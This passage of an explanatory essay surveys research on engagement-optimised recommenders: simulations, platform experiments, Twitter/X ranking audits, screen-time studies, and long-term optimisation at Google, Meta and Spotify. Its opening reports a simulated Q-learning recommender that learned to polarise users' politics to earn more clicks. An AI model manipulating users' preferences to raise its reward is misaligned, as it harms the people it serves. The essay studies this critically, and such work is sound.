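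A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out articles to find out which political side the user was on. If she was left-wing, it spent the second quarter showing her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. It spent the second half showing her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on much more often. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because nothing it did could polarise them in the simulation. The strategy also worked on types of user that were not included in training.

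A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the source with the best record, got a similar number of clicks. The company would therefore have lost few clicks by avoiding the manipulation, but the algorithm learned to manipulate users every time the researchers retrained it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also define exploiting such an opportunity: a recommender does so if it learns to make different choices from those the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected what users want. The far-sighted donut app meets this definition because it offers donuts only for the way they change the user. If donuts left her calm, it would offer her noodles, which earn 6, instead of donuts, which earn 5.

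*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, tested a remedy that penalises the recommender for shifting users' preferences. It scored the recommendations by the preferences that simulated users had at the time, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have had if the recommendations had been random. In one set of results, the recommender without a penalty scored 7.49 by current preferences but −0.08 by initial ones and −1.09 by those under random recommendations. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty therefore lowered the score by current preferences by about 30% but greatly raised the other two.

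A penalty would work in the donut model too. If the app loses 4 points for every evening its user has the craving, it gains nothing by creating the craving, whatever its horizon. But the same penalty does not make it cure a user who already has the craving. An app with γ = 0.9 would need a penalty of about 4.9 points to do that. The same kind of penalty would also stop a music teacher's app from giving anyone a taste for the piano, so the designer still has to decide which changes to penalise.

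In each of these studies, the researchers gave the simulated users the weakness that the algorithm went on to exploit. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news simulation happens by construction, and Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their simulation adds little to the understanding of how tampering would look in practice. The simulations are good evidence that if recommendations can change users in a profitable way, ordinary training can lead an algorithm to exploit this without anybody intending it, but they are no evidence of how often recommendations can change real users in this way.

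Real users would be harder to manipulate than simulated ones in some ways. Friends, news and rival apps also influence them, so a recommender could easily fail to detect a small effect that takes months to increase engagement. But a large platform learns from billions of interactions and could discover weaknesses in users that no researcher has thought to simulate.

### A sleep campaign that the recommender learned from

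A field experiment published in June 2026 found a lasting effect on real users, although it is not clear that their wants changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost did not guarantee that users would see a reminder, and it stopped once they had received one.

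The researchers analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from the other 90%. In the treated group 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group. During the campaign the treated group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall.

Night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign ended. Total use was about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference. The campaign had no measurable effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on time spent watching live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not cover.

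Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence to correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to show these videos. Users responded to the celebrities more than to their advice, so the recommender raised its estimates and kept showing related videos after the boost ended.

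If this is right, the campaign resembles the accidental donut. In the donut model, though, one unusual offer changes the user, while the campaign may have changed only the recommender's estimate of a user who had liked celebrities all along. The two would look much the same in a log, since in both cases the user starts consuming more of something after one unusual offer and does not stop.

The composition of the feeds partly supports the explanation. Among 38 categories of video, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in recommendations rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%. But celebrity entertainment itself, which the recommender had supposedly undersupplied, rose by a surprisingly small 0.6%, from 2.03%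 to 2.04%.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Assuming the campaign affected people only through the reminders, the researchers estimate that night-time use rose by 93% among users who would not have seen a reminder without the campaign. That is a very large response to a change in at most one of the roughly 400 videos the platform shows an average user in a day.

Luo and colleagues consider whether the reminders changed what users wanted by advertising celebrity videos. They argue that advertising alone would not explain why the recommender's offers changed. But users also became more likely to play the videos they were offered, in almost every category. The recommender may have become better at choosing videos within each category, or the users' appetite for videos may have grown. A follow-up experiment could distinguish these explanations by preventing the recommender from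 learning from the campaign for a random half of the treated users. If night-time use returned to normal in that half but not in the other, the recommender's learning would be the cause.

The researchers describe the change as a correction that improved the match between users and videos, and it probably was one, judged by what people watch. But the platform had started the campaign because it thought people were staying up too late, and people stayed on the app later after it than before.

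## Evidence from users of engagement-driven products

The sleep campaign changed a ranking for real users, but Luo and colleagues measured what people watched, not whether they were glad to have watched it. An ideal test of whether optimising for engagement gives users less of what they themselves value would randomly assign people to one of two feeds, identical except that one is ranked for engagement and the other by some other standard. Over several months, the researchers would ask both groups what they thought of what they saw.

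Three studies of Twitter, now called X, and one experiment across several platforms have some of these features. Experiments in which people use their phones less or leave a platform test the claim less directly, because they don't change the ranking.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, which it chose by predicting engagement such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants read both sets in one shuffled list and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether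 they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average.

| Participants' judgement | Ranked minus chronological, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
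| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets from a chronological feed. The ranked political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones.

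Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter's own experiments had found people spend more time on the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent would call the ranking a clear success, even though its users' answers suggest that it makes the feed only slightly better overall and worse on politics.

Readers of the ranked feed reported more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety). The researchers had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back. A study that measured only anger would have missed that the ranked feed stirred more emotion in general.

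Earlier studies had found that angry posts get more engagement, but it was often unclear whether the algorithm was responsible or people had chosen to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed helps separate these explanations because it contains posts from the accounts a person chose. The survey answers about political tweets also count against the possibility that people follow varied accounts but want the angriest posts from each, in which case promoting those posts would serve them well.

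Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each participant most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Giving people more of what they ask for might make many of their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided. That would be a success by the users' own standard, even if others thought it bad for politics.

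Participants did not spend weeks using one feed or the other, so the audit cannot show that prolonged engagement ranking leaves users less satisfied. They were also younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a large national survey. Participants were asked what they want to see when they use Twitter, and their answers are probably closer to plans made beforehand than to ratings given afterwards.

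### Likes, replies and what people say they value

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. The main sample was 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed.

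The researchers used rank correlation to compare how each person ranked a set of values with how those values ranked among the accounts they followed and in their feed. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. People's own rankings had a correlation of 0.30 with those of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the feed promoted. So people followed accounts that roughly matched their values, and the algorithm tended to pick out the posts from them that matched less well.

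The mismatch was mainly among Democrats, at −0.23 compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study that repeated the analysis, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans. The evidence for the general claim that X's feed works against its users' values therefore comes largely from Democrats.

One possible cause is the kinds of engagement the system learns from. Participants' likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no correlation with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to a post because they object to it.

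Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but Twitter's published weights from 2023 counted a predicted reply as up to 27 times as important as a predicted like. Suppose an algorithm applied the maximum weight to 1,000 engagements, of which 68 were replies and the rest were likes. The replies would contribute 68 × 27 = 1,836 to the total and the likes 932, so about two thirds of the total would come from the weakest indicator of what users value. A Democrat who argues with a post could then be shown more posts like it and argue with those too.

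Of the four causes, this would be a misread choice, as with the app that treated five donut orders as a request for a sixth. But Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism causally, and say that future work must. Their data on personal engagement are also limited, with 961 labelled events from 149 people. And general values are an imperfect guide to what people want to read. Someone who cares deeply about nature may come to X for football, and would not want the football posts replaced with posts about forests.

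### Six months with a different ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what people actually saw. They used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample was 9,386 American adults who used these sites on a computer, and the researchers randomly assigned them to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

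- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved insults and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that go against common stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced them with posts that a language model expected average members of both parties to find valuable and interesting.
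- Add News inserted news stories on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

The alternatives were meant mainly to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and they did so slightly. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The alternatives had no detectable effect on wellbeing. Users reported slightly worse recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD on a four-question index. Most of this decline came from two alternatives, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that news is often upsetting, that people may dislike having their beliefs contradicted, and that the added posts may have pushed out others that users found meaningful.

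The experiment shows that moving away from engagement does not by itself make a feed better for its users. However, nobody had asked these users which posts they wanted, and Add News gave them posts that someone else considered good for them. The experiment therefore cannot show how they would have judged a feed built from their own stated wishes.

The effects on time spent were small and mixed. On average, participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, any change should have reduced it. X may have been optimising for something else or predicting poorly. Either way, a feed can be driven by engagement without maximising it, and some changes to a ranking may cost the company nothing.

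Six months is long for an experiment on feeds. Stray and colleagues believe that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months, citing the paper with the chocolate and kale model. But only 3,739 people answered the last survey, and the extension could not work in mobile apps, where most people use social media.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change.

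One reason may be that, as Gauthier and colleagues conclude, first exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects on people's current political attitudes and on which accounts they follow. A user who follows a new account because the algorithm showed it to her will keep seeing its posts after she switches the algorithm off. This is path dependence in real users, but the experiment measured opinion and engagement, so it doesn't show whether users were pleased with the result.

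A chronological feed is a weaker point of comparison if the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, because the feed then includes posts from accounts the algorithm led them to. Milli and colleagues raise this problem with their own audit, and it could lead researchers to underestimate how much an engagement ranking changes what people see.

### The Digital Addiction experiment

Economists have also studied how much time people spend on these apps and whether they would have chosen that amount in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today increases demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use the app more today than they would have chosen beforehand.

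In 2020, Allcott and colleagues used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to recruit about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. They randomly assigned two treatments independently, so a participant could receive both, one or neither.

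The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks. During that time, the bonus group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. If people had cut back only for the money, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

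Participants predicted this persistence quite accurately but hardly acted on it. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began, so anyone who took the habit into account had a reason to cut down early, which would make it easier to earn the money later. Participants cut down early by at most about 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully consider their habits. Similarly, a user may know that eating a donut tonight will make it harder to resist one tomorrow, but ignore this when deciding whether to order.

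The limit treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people had to choose them in advance and could not raise them on the spot to keep using an app. When someone reached a limit, the phone closed the app, and in most versions of the treatment they could not immediately override it.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% of the people who had the tool used it, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted them. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

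People rarely buy commitment devices, but the *Digital Addiction* working paper notes that uptake of this tool was far higher than for almost all the devices in earlier research. One likely reason is that the surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they considered ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Low demand for commitment devices elsewhere may therefore be partly due to the effort of finding one and setting it up.

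The researchers also asked how much people valued the bonus compared with a fixed payment. Someone with no self-control problem should value the bonus for the money it brings, but someone who wants help to cut down may value it more. Of the participants, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted to give themselves an incentive. This method is close to the one Strack and Taubinsky recommend, since it measures in money how much people want to change their later behaviour. Estimates based on the bonus imply even larger self-control problems than those based on the limits.

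People were also slightly naive, though they could foresee most of the problem. Members of the control group underestimated their use over the following three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use of the apps.

### How much of the use was unwanted?

In the experiment, limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, in the long run if self-control problems disappeared entirely. The estimate is larger because using less today also weakens tomorrow's habit.

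A rough calculation from the bonus results gives a similar answer. After the payments ended, the savings were 19 and then 12 minutes a day in successive three-week periods. If they kept shrinking in the same proportion, the savings in all later periods would add up to

19/(1 − 12/19) ≈ 52

For every minute people saved while the bonus was in force, they would save another 52/56, or 0.93, of a minute afterwards. Someone whose self-control problem disappeared for good would save 22 minutes directly in each period and eventually about 20 more through weaker habits, for a total of 42. The full model uses different assumptions and gives 48.

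However, the limit group's reduction in use shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, whereas on this reasoning it should have grown as old habits faded. Allcott and colleagues say this is consistent with some loss of motivation. The 31% is therefore a prediction that depends on the model, unlike the observed 16%. The true long-run figure could also be higher than 31%, because the main estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely.

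People differ widely from the average. According to Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their time by more than a fifth. A company that changed its product for everyone based on the average would do little for people who did not want to change, and might annoy them.

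The main difficulty for the claim about engagement is that the researchers did not change any feed. The 31% covers all the time people would not have spent if they had kept to their earlier intentions, whatever tempted them. Some of that time went on web browsers, and some people would overuse a chronological feed too. The ranking could therefore be responsible for much of the unwanted time or very little.

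The experiment also predates the spread of short videos across platforms and took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more. The participants were adults who answered an advertisement, and weighting the sample to resemble the American population makes the estimated self-control problem larger.

### Small changes in wellbeing

In experiments, people feel only a little better when they cut down on these apps, which is less than one might expect given how much unwanted time they spend on them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran two large randomised experiments before the 2020 election in the United States. One group deactivated its Facebook or Instagram accounts for six weeks. The control group did so for only the first week, so the results measure the effect of five extra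 weeks away on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

The table sets these results beside the others. The researchers used somewhat different indexes, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What changed | Effect on wellbeing, in SD |
|---|---|
| Four weeks without Facebook, in an earlier experiment | +0.09 |
| Five extra weeks without Facebook | +0.06 |
| Five extra weeks without Instagram | +0.04 |
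| Three weeks of payments for using the six apps less | +0.09 |
| Self-set limits on the six apps | +0.04, not statistically significant |
| Five alternative rankings, over six months | No detectable effect |

An improvement of 0.09 SD would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about four of the others. Allcott and colleagues put this at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. In the Digital Addiction experiment, the gain came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

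An exploratory analysis of the deactivation experiments suggests that leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35 and leaving Instagram mainly benefited women under 25. If so, the average effect understates the benefit to these groups. But comparing many groups will sometimes turn up a difference by chance, so another experiment would need to confirm the finding.

The small effects on wellbeing found in deactivation experiments do not rule out a serious fault in the ranking, because deactivation removes the whole product. A person who leaves Facebook avoids the posts she regrets seeing but also loses invitations, family photographs and jokes, and these losses could cancel most of the gains. An improved ranking might keep the good parts and remove the bad ones, but deactivation experiments cannot test this.

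They are equally compatible with a ranking that does little harm. Using a product more than intended is often a minor irritation. The 2026 brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year. Across 254 million American social media users, that comes to roughly $20 billion a year. Other estimates in the brief put the value of a single platform to Americans at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. On these figures, people lose a good deal through overuse but gain considerably more from the platforms.

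We may also learn little from one person's departure about what would happen if everyone left. Someone who deactivates her account alone misses what her friends are still doing there. The brief cites a 2025 study by Bursztyn and others in which users reported a benefit from social media when considered in isolation, but the total became negative once the researchers included harm to non-users. Some people stay on a platform they would rather did not exist, and they would do so however it ranked content and without any weakness of will.

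### Official findings on TikTok, Meta and Google

Regulators and courts have begun to act before researchers can say how much each part of a product contributes. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the feed's recommender appeared to violate the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the notice, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults, when the content concerns topics such as sadness, isolation or body image.

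In February 2026 the Commission had also preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, and TikTok denied this. Both findings are provisional, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The November finding concerns how TikTok assessed the risks of its recommender and what it did to reduce them. The Commission could find a breach on those grounds without measuring how much the feed changes the average user's wellbeing.

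The feedback that the Commission describes resembles the food app that keeps offering donuts because the user keeps ordering them. Researchers could not tell from a viewing log alone whether the recommender led someone to watch more and more sad videos or her mood led her to look for them. Milli and colleagues recall a similar dispute about YouTube. Many people suspected that its recommendations led viewers to extreme political channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites. TikTok's recommender could still be responsible for what its users see, since they mostly watch what the feed gives them, but researchers need a comparison with a different feed to find out.

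In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first about social media addiction to reach trial, out of thousands pending, and call the law in this area unsettled. The verdict resolves one plaintiff's claim, so it does not show how engagement ranking affects users in general, and other juries may see different evidence.

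### Separating the ranking from everything around it

Plaintiffs, regulators and researchers all have to deal with products that combine several features. Infinite scroll removes a point where users might stop, autoplay starts the next video, and the ranking determines which video that is. These features may also strengthen each other's effects, in which case it makes little sense to divide the harm between them.

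Suppose a user spends the following number of unwanted minutes a day on an app:

| | Feed has a last page | Feed never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | 5 | 15 |
| Ranked for engagement | 10 | 40 |

If the company drops the engagement ranking but keeps the endless feed, she saves 25 minutes. If it keeps the ranking but adds a last page, she saves 30. Doing both would save 35 of the 40 minutes she loses now. The separate savings can't be added together, because their sum, 55 minutes, is more than she loses. An expert for the plaintiff could truthfully say that the ranking causes 25 of the 40 minutes, and an expert for the company could reply that it adds only 5 in an app with a last page.

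Researchers could detect this with an experiment on all four versions, but not with an audit of one feature. Researchers outside the companies can sometimes change a feature with a browser extension, as Stray and colleagues did, but they would normally need the platform's cooperation to run the full comparison on phones.

Such an experiment would still miss changes in what people post. If a ranking rewards outrage, some creators will learn to produce more of it, and their posts will then appear in chronological feeds too. Changing the ranking for a few thousand people leaves these incentives unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce hostility more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because creators would adapt. They may be right, but creators could also learn to imitate the qualities the new ranking rewards.

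More time on an app is also a poor sign of which features to remove, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose in advance to do without from features that are simply entertaining. A company could tell them apart by letting users choose in the morning which features to have that evening, much as the limit treatment let people limit their time in advance.

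The same experiment may also show how hard it should be to override a limit. Some participants could override a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not override it at all. Allcott and colleagues are analysing these versions with two other researchers. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait might protect people almost as well as a strict limit and still let them change their minds for a good reason. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit at once.

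### From feeds to food

This evidence does not show that a food app that ranks dishes by expected orders harms its customers. Unlike a social media post, a delivered donut costs money and takes time to arrive, and people can eat far fewer donuts in an evening than they can read posts. The wait could make a delivered donut less tempting than one in a shop window, especially if O'Donoghue and Rabin are right that most time inconsistency concerns the present moment. However, an app can reach hungry people anywhere, not just those walking past a shop.

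In a study of grocery deliveries, Sadoff and colleagues found that people shifted towards snacks when the food was in front of them. But the customers all chose from the same 20 foods, and no recommender decided which foods to promote.

A trial of a real food app could test the claim more directly than most studies of feeds, because a meal has a clear end and people can judge it the next day. The company would randomly assign customers to two groups, ranking dishes by expected orders for the first and by the ratings similar customers gave the morning after for the second. Both groups would see the same restaurants, prices and photographs. The researchers would record what people ordered and how healthy it was. They would also ask people at lunchtime what they hoped to eat, and the next morning whether they were glad of what they had eaten. If the first group ate less healthily but was just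 as satisfied the next morning, its customers' health might still suffer, but by their own judgement the ranking would have served them as well as the other one.

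## What happened when platforms optimised for longer periods

Some companies have tried to optimise their recommenders for outcomes weeks away instead of the next click. To do this, they have to measure a recommendation's long-run effect, which is hard because a single recommendation has very little effect on what a user does over the next two months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's health over a lifetime.

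### Why the long run is hard to learn

Suppose that recommending a podcast once adds an average of one minute to a user's listening over the next 60 days, and that users' total listening times have a standard deviation of 1,000 minutes. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 16 million users in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably. If it made 60 such recommendations to each user and the effects added up to an hour, it would need only about 4,400 users per group, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect.

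The company would also have to decide which recommendation deserves credit. In an example from Maystre and colleagues, a user finds a podcast on the search page, later recommendations remind her of it, and she is still listening to it two months later. The first recommendation may have been valuable only because the others followed. At Spotify, the audio streaming service where the researchers work, separate teams run different parts of the app, and each optimises its own part for immediate results.

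Another difficulty is that two items can have almost the same long-run value. In the earlier model, where a user is either fresh or tired, always offering noodles is worth 60 to an app with γ = 0.9 if the user starts fresh. Offering a donut tonight and noodles from then on is worth 59.5. An app that overestimates the value of the second plan by 1% will offer the donut. If it repeats this error whenever the user is fresh, it will alternate between the two dishes, which is worth only 57.4.

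Mladenov and colleagues gave the recommender in their chocolate and kale model a noisy reading of the user's satisfaction and trained it ten times. Its estimates of the long-run value of chocolate and kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and it chose very badly. Long-run value may be even harder to estimate for real recommenders, because their choices can affect a user's state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

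Their remedy, called action aggregation, makes the recommender repeat each choice several times before choosing again. Suppose the donut app must offer the same dish for five evenings. Noodles are still worth 60, but five evenings of donuts followed by noodles are worth 54.9. The gap has grown from 0.5 to 5.1, so the app would now choose donuts only if it overestimated their value by more than 9%.

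Repetition makes the app less flexible. With γ = 0.7, the best plan in the donut model is to alternate, which is worth 21.0, but an app that must repeat each dish for five evenings can do no better than 20.0. Mladenov and colleagues prove that repeating each choice k times costs at most

2kL/(1 − γ)

where L is the most that an item's long-run value can change in one step. The cost is small when the user's state changes slowly, as satisfaction does in their model, and higher in the donut model, where it can change overnight.

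Another, looser rule penalises the recommender whenever it switches items. The recommender then keeps its current choice until the expected gain from switching exceeds the penalty, so it can still react quickly to a sudden change. In simulations, repeating each choice three or five times nearly doubled the recommender's performance in the best case. The penalty helped less, and setting it too high made performance worse than having none. The experiments did not include real users, who might well object to getting the same recommendation five times in a row.

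A long A/B test uses the same principle without restricting the menu. The company keeps each user on one version of its ranking for weeks or months, which gives thousands of small effects time to add up.

### Fewer ads and fewer notifications

Google used long tests to study the advertisements beside its search results. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company measured changes in how inclined people were to interact with ads. The paper calls a fall "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness". Mladenov and colleagues, who cite the research, describe the changes as slow and lasting for months.

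Suppose a page shows two ads and each gets a click in 3% of searches, for a total of 6 clicks per 100 searches. Adding two lower-quality ads cuts the average to 2% but raises the total to 8, so four ads do better in a short test. If users then learn that the ads are often a waste of time and click 30% less, the total falls to 5.6, and the company would have done better with two ads. An experimenter can isolate this learning by showing two groups different numbers of ads for some months, then giving both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned earlier.

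*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a commentary on Google's research, reports that Google found showing fewer ads brought in less money at first and more later. Google's abstract of the original paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes changes in how people clicked on ads to the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked. The company gave ad quality more weight in its auction and cut the ad load on its mobile search page by 50%. The researchers also built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that not every decision would need a months-long test.

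These results are good evidence that a short horizon can cost a company money. They have little to do with temptation, since people who learn to ignore poor ads are judging them accurately. The abstract stresses user satisfaction, but the researchers measured ad quality by relevance and by the pages the ads led to, and did not ask people whether they were satisfied.

Facebook's analysts saw a similar reversal when they cut notifications. In a post quoted by *Analytics at Meta* (2023), they describe a test in which some users got only a few notifications. These users used Facebook less at first, but the analysts suspected that satisfied users would come back on their own and kept the test running for a year. Their use slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number of notifications. The analysts report that satisfaction rose too.

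After a test of a few weeks, the company would probably have kept the extra notifications. Sending fewer is welcome for anyone who dislikes interruptions, but it is less clearly good for a user who wanted to spend less time on Facebook, because she may have ended up spending more time there.

Instagram cut its notifications in another way. An earlier model predicted only whether a user would click on a notification. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much difference the notification makes. Suppose Ana opens Instagram on 90% of evenings without a notification and 91% with one, and Ben opens it on 20% without and 30% with. If Ana clicks on notifications more often, the earlier model would send them to her, although they barely change how often she opens the app. The newer model would send them to Ben. Meta reports that it sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline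 in engagement.

This stops the company from bothering people who would have come anyway, but it also directs notifications to the people most swayed by them. If Ben had decided to spend the evening reading, he is among those a notification is most likely to tempt, like the smell from a donut shop.

### How Spotify looked beyond the first listen

Spotify's usual method for recommending new podcasts was to predict how likely a user was to listen to each one and pick the podcast with the highest probability. Maystre and colleagues noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. They changed the ranking in four steps:

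1. For each podcast, they found users who had listened to it for the first time more than 60 days earlier, anywhere in the app.
2. They counted on how many of the next 59 days each of these users returned to it.
3. They trained a model to predict that number from a user's general taste in audio.
4. For each possible recommendation, they combined this prediction with the existing estimate of the probability of a first listen.

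The score of a podcast is then

probability of a first listen × (1 + expected number of return days)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a comedy podcast, which they would then return to on 2 days, and a 6% chance of trying a history podcast, which they would return to on 9 days. The old ranking puts the comedy podcast first. Under the new ranking, the comedy podcast scores 0.10 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and the history podcast scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6, so the history podcast comes first.

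The method avoids much of the noise because it tracks only what the user does with the recommended podcast. It also learns from every first listen, including those that began with a search. In an illustrative experiment on past data, Maystre and colleagues found that this structure could cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000, compared with a general-purpose method.

The researchers first tested the new ranking on a banner that showed each user one podcast they had never tried. Editors in 12 markets had chosen 3 to 74 shows for it, all exclusive to Spotify. The researchers randomly assigned users to the old ranking, the new one or one of two simplified versions, and followed them for 60 days. All the rankings would have shown the same podcast to 37% of users, so the results cover the other 63%.

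Among these users, those with the new ranking listened to their recommended podcast for 81% more minutes over the 60 days, and on 32% more days, than those with the old ranking. The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans did not account for the increase. Fewer people with the new ranking tried their recommended podcast in the first place.

The 81% increase applies only to minutes spent on the recommended show, not to all podcast listening or all use of Spotify. The test also showed that the model's predictions were almost exactly right for people who noticed a podcast on a banner, even though the researchers had trained it partly on people who had searched for one and might be keener.

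A second test lasted nine weeks and covered a row of recommendations near the top of the home screen, drawn from tens of thousands of eligible podcasts. In the eighth week, users with the new ranking spent 1.7% more time in total listening to podcasts than the control group. The number of people who found a podcast they kept listening to, defined as listening on at least three days and for at least two hours in the first six weeks, rose by 5.4%. Much of the gain in listening time appeared only after several weeks, so an early measurement would have underestimated it.

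Spotify's reward counts the days on which a user returns, so ten minutes of listening in an evening adds as much to it as five hours. This should limit compulsive listening. However, the reward favours podcasts with frequent episodes, because a listener who keeps up with a weekly show has new episodes on only eight or nine of the 59 days.

Maystre and colleagues describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, but they measured it by users' listening. Returning to a podcast for weeks after choosing it freely is better evidence of liking it than a single click. They did not ask listeners, though, whether the extra podcast minutes had replaced something they valued more, such as music or sleep.

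### What Pinterest and Netflix reward now

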